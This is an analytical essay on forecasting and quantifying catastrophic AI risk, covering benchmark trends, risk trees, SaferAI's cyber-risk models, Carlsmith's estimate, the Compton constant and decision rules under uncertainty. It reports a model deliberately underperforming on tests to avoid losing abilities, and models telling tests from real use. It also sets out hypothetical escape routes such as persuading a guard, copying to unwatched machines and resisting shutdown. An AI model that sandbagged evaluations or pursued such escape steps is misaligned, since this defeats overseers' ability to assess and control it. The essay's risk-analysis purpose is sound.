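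Two recent tests give an idea of how fast AI is improving. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, the best score on its expert-level questions was 8 percent. Chen and colleagues cite 24.9 percent for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 50.7 percent for xAI's Grok 4 in July. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with tools, which account for some of the gain. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in about a year.

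Forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be too low, but there are exceptions. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images, and Phan and colleagues were about right when they wrote that models could plausibly pass 50 percent on their exam by the end of 2025. Predictions that AI would soon replace a whole profession have often overestimated progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

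Opinions about the long term are even less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, moved from 2164 to 2116.

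An estimator who relies on experts' guesses about test scores should probably raise those guesses. But scores on the two recent tests can't show how much to raise an estimate about a superintelligence, because full marks on either would mean matching human experts or professionals, and an AI might go well beyond them.

### How estimates go wrong

A tester may fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a small open model shifted opinions by about 6 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues had it write at least twelve replies each time and used a second model to pick the most persuasive, the shift rose to about 9 points, as much as a version of GPT-4o achieved. Testing the small model alone would have missed about a third of the shift it could produce with this setup.

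Models can also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Other researchers found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from real use. This is a serious problem for testing a superintelligence, which would probably be good at looking weak if it tried.

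Some errors make models look more capable than they are. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from a popular benchmark 57 percent of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. So success on a task that is new to the model is strong evidence of ability, but failure is weak evidence of inability, especially when the tester made a modest effort.

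Superintelligence also lacks a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. A calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions come true about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but nobody can check it for superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of artificial general intelligence have been resolved, so nobody has a track record on them. Even the data on existing systems are patchy. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones and became an audit of the evidence, because benchmarks changed between versions and many results depended on a few sources. Forecasts that extrapolate the same dataset are also not independent, so five of them provide much less evidence than five independent forecasts would.

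Finally, no result in the next few years would contradict some estimates, such as a 5 percent chance that a superintelligence could build a protein factory. Analysts can address this by adding related predictions that people can check sooner. For example, someone who says 5 percent and someone who says 95 percent ought to disagree about whether AI will design a working protein motor by 2028. If they don't, their numbers probably reflect attitudes more than expectations.

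### Strategies that nobody can list

A more basic objection from people who assume the worst is that estimators only consider strategies they can think of. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as it does, so a weaker player can't list the program's winning moves in advance. In the real world, even someone who sees the whole plan may not foresee what it will do. Yudkowsky imagines sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. A craftsman could follow every step and still be surprised by the cold air, because nobody then knew that a gas cools as it expands.

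Experimental evidence suggests that people don't notice what is missing from a list. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each was to blame. When the researchers left out several major causes, the share assigned to "all other problems" rose to only 14 percent, when it should have risen to about 47 percent.

Estimators reply that they can predict a result without listing the strategies. Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, and calculating this doesn't require knowing what moves either will make. A good upper bound also covers strategies that nobody has thought of. For example, a careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence, and no method can decrypt a message encrypted with a properly used one-time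 pad without the key.

The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes, can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a list. Suppose security testers break into a system 200 times, and 30 of those break-ins each use a technique seen in no other break-in. The method then puts the chance that the next successful break-in uses a new technique at about 30/200, or 15 percent. But this assumes that the next attacker resembles the previous ones. Elo ratings likewise come from games that people have played, and nobody has played any against a superintelligence.

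Suppose an analyst has blocked ten ways of persuading the guard. Because the prisoner might find an eleventh, the estimated chance of success should fall only a little for a human and hardly at all for a superintelligence. But this doesn't justify treating the ability as certain, because there may be no eleventh way. Inventors spent centuries trying to design a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible.

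## From an ability to the probability of a catastrophe

An AI that can find a flaw in any browser causes harm only if somebody, or the AI itself, uses that ability against a target that matters and gets past whoever is trying to stop it. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats an ability as a source of risk, not as a risk in itself. The chain of events from an ability to a harm is a risk pathway, and the probability of a catastrophe depends on the whole chain.

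An AI can have a dangerous ability without making a catastrophe likely. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, which would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. GovAI examined two ways of doing this and found no single technical step that was holding attackers back. An AI that solved one hard technical problem might therefore not make the catastrophe much more likely.

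### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers usually draw risk pathways as trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND if the accident needs all of them and OR if any one is enough. An event tree starts from the first thing to go wrong and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it holds or fails.

Suppose an AI can get out of its computer by persuading a guard, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or by exploiting a software flaw. The second route needs both a usable flaw (20 percent) and a connection to reach it (50 percent), so it has a 10 percent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 percent.

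An event tree can then account for what happens after an escape. If an alarm detects 80 percent of escapes, and staff who hear it manage to cut the AI off 90 percent of the time, they stop 72 percent of escapes. The chance that the AI gets out and stays out is then 0.37 × 0.28, or about 10 percent.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a method for turning AI test scores into estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cybercrime. In one of their scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people hold small firms' data to ransom. The steps are:

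1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers list types of attacker, target and attack. Their example lists give 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and the near-duplicates, and favour attacks that are already common and that AI would make easier. They ended up with nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states.
2. **Break each scenario down.** Annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attacks each one makes in a year, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a success. The researchers split the chance of success into steps such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. An attack succeeds only if every step does.
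3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** For the ransom scenario, they assumed 10 groups making 200 attacks each, a 6.4 percent success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which comes to about $102 million a year. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
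4. **Pick indicators.** These are measurements of what an AI can do. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Uplift is the difference that AI makes to each number in the model. Experts are told the hardest benchmark task that an imagined AI can reliably do, and estimate how likely the attackers would be to complete a given step with its help. They give a best guess, a low and a high figure, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Then they discuss their answers and revise them.
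6. **Combine the estimates by simulation.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each number from that expert's range, and calculates the annual damage. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

The fifth step is slow. The ransom scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts instead of using human ones.

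### What the cyber models found

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios damage rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others because it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

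Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransom attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which left out the rare, very expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

The results are very uncertain. For the ransom scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a 90 percent range of about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Human experts expected much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.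 The figures for October 2025 are also out of date, because AI has since become much better at hacking.

One critic of the method would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will join in, and if firms lose a lot of money, they will improve their defences. An expert can allow for both effects, but SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success. SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts who answer a broad one may be imagining different attacks. The critic answers that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the two. This seems right, and is a good reason to ask both kinds of question and investigate any difference between the answers.

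GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of experts about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The experts' median probability of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available.

### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

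SaferAI's cyber models start from crimes that already happen and estimate how much worse AI would make them. Nobody has lost control of a superintelligence, so there is no baseline to adjust. Murray and colleagues discuss a similar problem in estimating the risk that amateurs will attack a uranium plant. If no amateurs do this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so an analyst would have to estimate the risk from scratch.

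The AI also now chooses the target and the method itself, and may choose ones that nobody has modelled, whereas an AI used as a tool only makes a known attacker more effective. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

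Their method is designed for risks with little or no history. Assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its openings to act on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from each ability and backwards from each harm, and consider what could go wrong because the system is incompetent as well as because it is competent. They also write down their assumptions. One of their formulas is:

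P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

For loss of control, the middle term would be the AI's own propensity to use the ability harmfully.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact probabilities, because nobody has the data for anything finer. Bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an assessor can only say that each of the three terms is between 10 and 100 percent, the product is between 0.1 and 100 percent.

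### One hidden cause behind every step

Suppose that to escape human control for good, an AI has to get out of its computer, copy itself to machines nobody is watching, get enough money to keep running, and withstand every attempt to shut it down. An analyst considers each step separately and gives it a 30 percent chance of success. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

That calculation assumes that success at one step tells us nothing about the others. Suppose instead that the analyst is unsure how able the system is. There is a 30 percent chance that it is so able that each step is 90 percent likely to work. Otherwise, each step has only about a 4 percent chance. The average for each step is still 30 percent, since 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.043 is 0.3. But the chance that all four succeed is now:

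0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.043⁴ ≈ 0.197

This is about 20 percent, or 24 times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the system is very able.

The analyst could have avoided the mistake by asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the AI gets out of its computer, the chance that it is the very able kind rises from 30 to 90 percent, so the analyst should expect it to succeed at the remaining steps too.

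| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance if the earlier steps worked |
|---|---|---|
| Get out of its computer | 30% | 30% |
| Copy itself to unwatched machines | 30% | 81% |
| Obtain enough money | 30% | 90% |
| Withstand attempts to shut it down | 30% | 90% |

A weaker hidden cause has a smaller effect. If the very able system had a 70 percent chance at each step, and the average chance per step stayed at 30 percent, the chance of completing all four steps would be about 7 percent. At 50 percent it would be 2 percent. Success at one step can also make later steps harder, for example if people notice the escape and go on alert. If we know only that each step has a 30 percent chance, the chance of completing all four could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent.

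Nuclear engineers use the term "common cause" for a single event that makes several safeguards fail. If two pumps each fail once in every thousand times they are needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. A flood that could stop both pumps makes joint failure more likely than that. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators.

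Superintelligence is an unusually strong common cause of success at each step because it is broad by definition. A superintelligent system would be good at hacking, persuasion, making money and avoiding detection, so an analyst who is unsure whether a system is superintelligent is unsure about every step for the same reason. It is more reasonable to treat the steps of a human crime as independent, because a criminal who is brilliant at breaking into computers may be hopeless at laundering the proceeds.

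Faulty tests are another common cause. Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance would make every estimate based on those tests too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other number in the model.

Most current risk models nevertheless assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Accounting for every connection is hard because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten in a model with five numbers to 45 in a model with ten. SaferAI's cyber models address part of the problem by estimating the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, and by tying the estimates to the same AI's benchmark scores.

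### Routes that nobody included

An analyst can also underestimate the risk by modelling one route carefully and forgetting the others. If the four-step escape has a 0.8 percent chance, but routes that nobody thought of have a combined chance of 5 percent, the true figure is about 5.8 percent. A more careful estimate of the four steps would barely change that total. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term to a tree to cover missing routes. SaferAI sets this term to zero in its models for simplicity, but acknowledges that they don't include every route.

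Combining routes as though they were independent can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are ten routes, each with four steps like those above and a 20 percent chance of working, and the same hidden cause affects them all. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 89 percent. The correct figure is about 30 percent, because a very able system will almost certainly succeed by at least one route, while a less able one will almost certainly fail at all ten.

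Ignoring a common cause makes a long chain of steps look too unlikely and a long list of routes look too dangerous. An analyst who makes both errors can't assume that they cancel out.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the best-known attempt to estimate the whole risk. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a probability to each premise of an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He first published the report in April 2021, with these figures:

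| Premise, assuming that the ones above it are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AIs that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
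| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, they give about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The estimate is very sensitive to small, consistent biases. If Carlsmith's first five figures were each ten points too low, the corrected estimate would be 12 percent, and if they were each ten points too high, it would be 1.8 percent. The report's reviewers gave their own probabilities, which ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

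Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier premises are true, so the premises need not be independent. But those conditions are hard to imagine fully. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to picture a world in which AIs have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Such AIs are probably very able, which makes a complete loss of human power more likely, but people would also have had a very clear warning, which makes it less likely.

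The same abilities affect several steps of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the capability in Carlsmith's first premise as outperforming the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. An AI that greatly exceeded this standard could take power from humanity more easily, so a reader who raises the probability of either the capability or a takeover should usually raise the other.

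### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Max Tegmark and colleagues, proposes a narrower figure called the Compton constant, the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. The name comes from an apocryphal story that Arthur Compton supported the Trinity test after estimating a chance below 3 in 100,000 that it would ignite the atmosphere.

Tegmark and colleagues study oversight in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger one, which may in turn supervise an even stronger one. They tested language models in four games that imitate this. When the supervised AI was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debating game, but less than 14 percent in each of the other three. They accept that their games are simplified and say more realistic tests would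 be needed to estimate the constant. Still, the results suggest that it could be far higher than Compton's figure.

The Compton constant can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's estimate. It applies to one attempt to oversee a superintelligence that already exists, whereas Carlsmith's figure also includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. If his first two premises are true, his 2021 figures imply a risk of about 10 percent.

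The risk also depends on how often people attempt oversight. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, and people make one attempt a month, they have a 30 percent chance of keeping control for ten years. With one attempt a year, they have a 90 percent chance. For this reason, Tegmark and colleagues want researchers to estimate the frequency of attempts as well as the constant.

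A common cause would change this result too. The 1 percent might be the chance that the oversight method doesn't work on superintelligences at all, in which case the other 99 percent is the chance that it always works. The chance of keeping control would then be 99 percent whether people made one attempt or 120. Making fewer attempts would help only if people used the time to find a better method.

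### Are such figures worth having?

Many people object that these estimates are falsely precise. A figure such as 5 percent is a product of guesses here, though it looks like a measurement. Other informed people reach answers thousands of times smaller or more than ten times larger. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much it depends on one doubtful step.

The usual reply is that a decision to release a system assumes something about the probability of a catastrophe even if nobody states a figure. If a company would hold back any system with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, then when it releases one, it is acting as though the chance is no higher than that. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times more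 can clearly be shown to be wrong.

This is a good argument for stating a figure, but it doesn't make the figure accurate. Researchers can eventually use data on cybercrime losses to correct a model of cyber risk, but nobody could use a permanent loss of control to improve the next estimate.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is a useful precedent. It was more useful for showing which failures mattered than for its overall figure. Critics attacked its probabilities, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for part of the work. But the study had found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

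Analysts can avoid some of the false precision by publishing the parts of an estimate separately. In the four-step example, they could give a 30 percent chance that the system is very able, a 66 percent chance that it escapes for good if it is, and almost no chance that it does if it isn't. A reader who thinks 30 percent is too low can then substitute another figure. Assuming that the system is very able means using 100 percent, which raises the total from 20 to 66 percent.

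## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are uncertain

Two analysts who agree on every estimate can still disagree about what to do if they use different decision rules. Four rules matter most here. In the formulas, u(a, s) is the payoff of action a if the world is in state s, and p(s) is the probability of that state.

- To maximise expected value, multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total: max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).
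- Under maximin, choose the action whose worst payoff is least bad: max_a min_s u(a, s).
- Under minimax regret, choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a payoff and the best available payoff in the same state: min_a max_s [max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)].
- Under maxmin expected utility, take a set C of probabilities that all seem reasonable, find each action's lowest expected payoff across the set, and choose the action for which that figure is highest: max_a min_(p in C) Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).

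### One decision under four rules

Suppose a company has built a powerful AI and doesn't know whether it has a dangerous ability, such as talking a guard into releasing it. The company can deploy the AI freely, deploy it with limits, or hold it back. The payoffs below measure how good or bad each outcome is for everyone. They account for the chance that the AI never uses the ability, or that somebody stops it.

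| | Ability absent | Ability present | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value if the ability is 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy freely | 100 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | −405 |
| Deploy with limits | 60 | −500 | −500 | 500 | 32 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the ability is present, free deployment has an expected value of 100 − 10,100p, and limited deployment has one of 60 − 560p. Free deployment is best when p is below about 0.4 percent, limited deployment is best between that and about 10.7 percent, and holding back is best above that.

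A company using maximin holds back regardless of p, because holding back has the best worst-case payoff, 0. A company using minimax regret also holds back, because the most it can miss out on by doing so is 100.

Suppose the company uses maxmin expected utility and thinks p is between 0.1 and 5 percent. Both kinds of deployment have their lowest expected value at 5 percent, so the company compares the figures in the last column and chooses to deploy with limits. If the top of its range were 15 percent, deploying with limits would have an expected value of −24 at that probability, and the company would hold back.

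With these payoffs, all four rules favour holding back once everyone accepts that p is above 10.7 percent, so the choice of rule matters only for abilities that the system probably lacks.

Suppose that holding back lets a careless rival deploy a similar AI, so that the payoffs of holding back become −50 and −2,000. Under maximin the company switches to limited deployment, because losing 500 is better than losing 2,000. Limited deployment is now better than holding back in both columns, so every sensible rule would prefer it. But this assumes that limited deployment keeps the rival out. If the rival would deploy either way and the losses add up, the company could lose 2,500 with limited deployment, and under maximin it would hold back again.

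### Using a range of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the last rule its foundations. It starts from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. People who can win $100 by betting on a colour don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this. Preferring to bet on black from urn A implies that black has less than a 50 percent chance in urn B, and preferring to bet on red from urn A implies the same about red, yet the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

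A range of probabilities does explain it. Someone who thinks that between 30 and 70 percent of the balls in urn B are black, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, values either bet on urn B at $30 and either bet on urn A at $50. If they toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, the value rises to $50, because they then have a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, including a preference for this kind of hedge, acts as though they had a set of probabilities and used the least favourable one.

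Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, points out that this rule matches expected utility maximisation when the set contains a single probability, and maximin when it contains every possible one. An analyst can therefore move gradually from the first to the second by widening the range. People then argue about where the range should end. In the company's case, one adviser can settle the decision by persuading the others to raise the top of the range from 5 to 15 percent.

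The rule can also lead to strange choices. Suppose exactly one of two parts of an AI is faulty, and the company can repair only one. Repairing the right part is worth 100, repairing the wrong one is worth −50, and a general check is worth 10 either way. If each part has between a 30 and 70 percent chance of being the faulty one, either repair could have an expected value as low as −5, so the company chooses the check. Yet whatever the true probability, one of the repairs has an expected value of at least 25. As a remedy, Stewart discusses discarding every option that isn't best under at least one probability in the set, and then applying the rule to the rest.

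Limits beat both alternatives at every value of p between 1 and 5 percent. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the term "objectively rational" for a choice that is at least as good under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" for one that only has the better minimum. If the range is 0.1 to 5 percent, choosing limits over free deployment is rational only in the subjective sense, because free deployment would be reasonable for someone who put p at 0.1 percent.

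*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes a dislike of unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means paying more attention to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Either can be a reason for caution. If the company learned that p was exactly 0.3 percent, an analyst who disliked only unknown probabilities would deploy without limits, but one who treated the bad outcome as though it were twice as likely would still want them.

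### Schneier's objections to worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) complains that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He gives four reasons this leads to bad decisions, and the company's choice is a good test of them.

Schneier objects that worst-case thinkers ignore the losses caution causes. In the original table, a company using maximin gives up a payoff of 60 even if the chance of the ability is one in a million, and it would still do so if the payoff were 60 million. Maximin does count a loss that appears in the worst outcome, which is why adding the rival changed the company's choice. But if the rival's deployment lost only 400 in the bad case, the company would hold back again, because a loss of 400 is smaller than a loss of 500. It would do this even if the ability were almost certainly absent,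 in which case choosing limits would gain 60 and holding back would lose 50.

Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers expect others to prove that the worst case is impossible. Developers can rarely prove this about an AI's abilities, so the "ability present" column stays in the table, and under maximin it counts the same at one in a million as at 90 percent. But Schneier also says that people who propose a change should have to justify it, and deploying a new AI is a change. Expected value sets a more reasonable burden of proof. The company needs good reasons to think that p is below 10.7 percent before it deploys with limits, and below 0.4 percent before it deploys freely. The second standard is demanding, but it is much easier to meet than proving that the ability is impossible.

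Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking can support either side of a decision. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run out of power and fall into anarchy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so anyone who tried to guard against all of them would have to reject every option.

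Maximin doesn't cause that sort of paralysis, because one worst outcome is usually less bad than the others. It's also reasonable for the company to change its mind when a rival appears. The problem is that a single outlandish story can change the answer too. Once the rival is in the table, anyone who can imagine limited deployment losing 2,001 can get a company that uses maximin to hold back again, however unlikely the story is. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 2,001 makes almost no difference to a company maximising expected value. A reader of Schneier's blog thought this complaint was the same as the one about costs. The two overlap, since listing the costs on both sides helps with each, but even a full list doesn't stop an unlikely story from changing the answer.

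Schneier's final objection, that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, is the strongest against maximin. Suppose p is 5 percent and a perfect test could reveal whether the ability is present. The company could then deploy freely if it was absent and hold back if it was present, which has an expected value of 95. Without the test, its best option has an expected value of 32, so the test is worth up to 63. Under maximin the test is worth nothing, because the worst outcome is 0 with or without it. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a related result about choosing treatments or policies when the data can't fully determine their effects. In its setting, people who use maximin keep the status quo regardless of the data.

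Another of Schneier's readers defended worst-case thinkers by arguing that nobody knows the probabilities of nearly unique events, and that inventing them can be worse than admitting ignorance, as it was when bankers invented them to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis. This is a fair warning about superintelligence, but it is a better argument for using a range of probabilities than for maximin. A company that puts p between 0.1 and 5 percent admits that it doesn't know the figure, and under maxmin expected utility it would still pay up to 63 for the test.

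### When precaution is rational

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it, and argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Rawls thought maximin suited only decisions in which people can't trust any estimate of the probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

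The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with the case of a New Yorker choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash, so someone following maximin must stay in New York however safe flying is. If the chance of a fatal crash is one in ten million, staying maximises expected value only if dying would be about ten million times as bad as missing the better job. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but only when maximising expected utility would do about as well. In the company's case, that means when p is above 10.7 percent or not far below it.

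*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed mainly about morality, not decision theory. This matters for AI because the traveller risks only their own life, whereas a company that deploys a dangerous system also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's three features into conditions for rational precaution and added a fourth, that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option is clearly more sensible.

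Gardiner's conditions make a good case against deploying a superintelligence freely. Estimates of its abilities are unreliable, and if a loss of 10,000 stands for human extinction, few people would risk it to gain 100 instead of 60. The case against limited deployment is weaker because people may care a great deal about the 60, especially if it includes cures for serious diseases, and may be able to bear a loss of 500.

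The condition that threats must be realistic is hard to apply. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that without some such requirement, people would have to take precautions against any catastrophe anyone imagined. But Sunstein points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a judgement about its probability. So even Gardiner's version of maximin needs a rough estimate of probability.

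Sunstein rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because the objection assumes that people know the probabilities. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that officials can usually at least put a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. They may then need to know only the breakeven point. Two officials who put p at 1 percent and 8 percent don't have to settle their disagreement, because limits beat both alternatives at either figure.

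When no one can estimate even a range of probabilities, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. He warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health and wealth. He also imagines a society that spends so much on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability that it has nothing left to address very bad harms that are 90 percent likely.

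An article in Lawfare is more favourable to maximin, and calls AI a prime example of a technology that officials should regulate this way instead of waiting until they can measure the costs and benefits. Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn, even if people end up taking too many.

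### Losses that nobody can undo

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. Their argument relies on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not delay preventive measures if waiting could have irreversible consequences.

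Expected value supports part of this argument, because a test before deployment is worth much more when the mistake is permanent. The perfect test was worth 63 to a company that could lose 10,000. If the company could instead notice the problem and withdraw the AI after losing only 200, free deployment would have an expected value of 85 when p is 5 percent, and the test would add only 10.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. A rival may gain a lead that nobody can reverse, or people may die of diseases that an AI would have cured, a loss that Nick Bostrom tries to account for in his life-expectancy model. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution only if the company can still deploy later without losing most of the benefit.

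### Pascal's mugging

Expected value has the opposite weakness from maximin, because a tiny probability of a vast loss can outweigh everything else. The sensible version of this idea, from Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. If free deployment could lose 10,000, holding back is better when p is above about 1 percent. If it could lose a trillion, the threshold falls to about one in ten billion.

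Nobody can be that confident about what a superintelligence could do, because any argument that an ability is impossible may contain a mistake. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a trillion means an expected loss of 10 million, so the company would hold back, as it would under maximin.

Yudkowsky named the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. An unarmed stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill some enormous number of people. You almost certainly don't believe him, but he can name any number he likes. If you assign a probability of p(N) to a threat to kill N people, the expected number of deaths is N × p(N). This grows without limit unless p(N) falls roughly as fast as 1/N or faster, so otherwise some N is large enough that you would pay.

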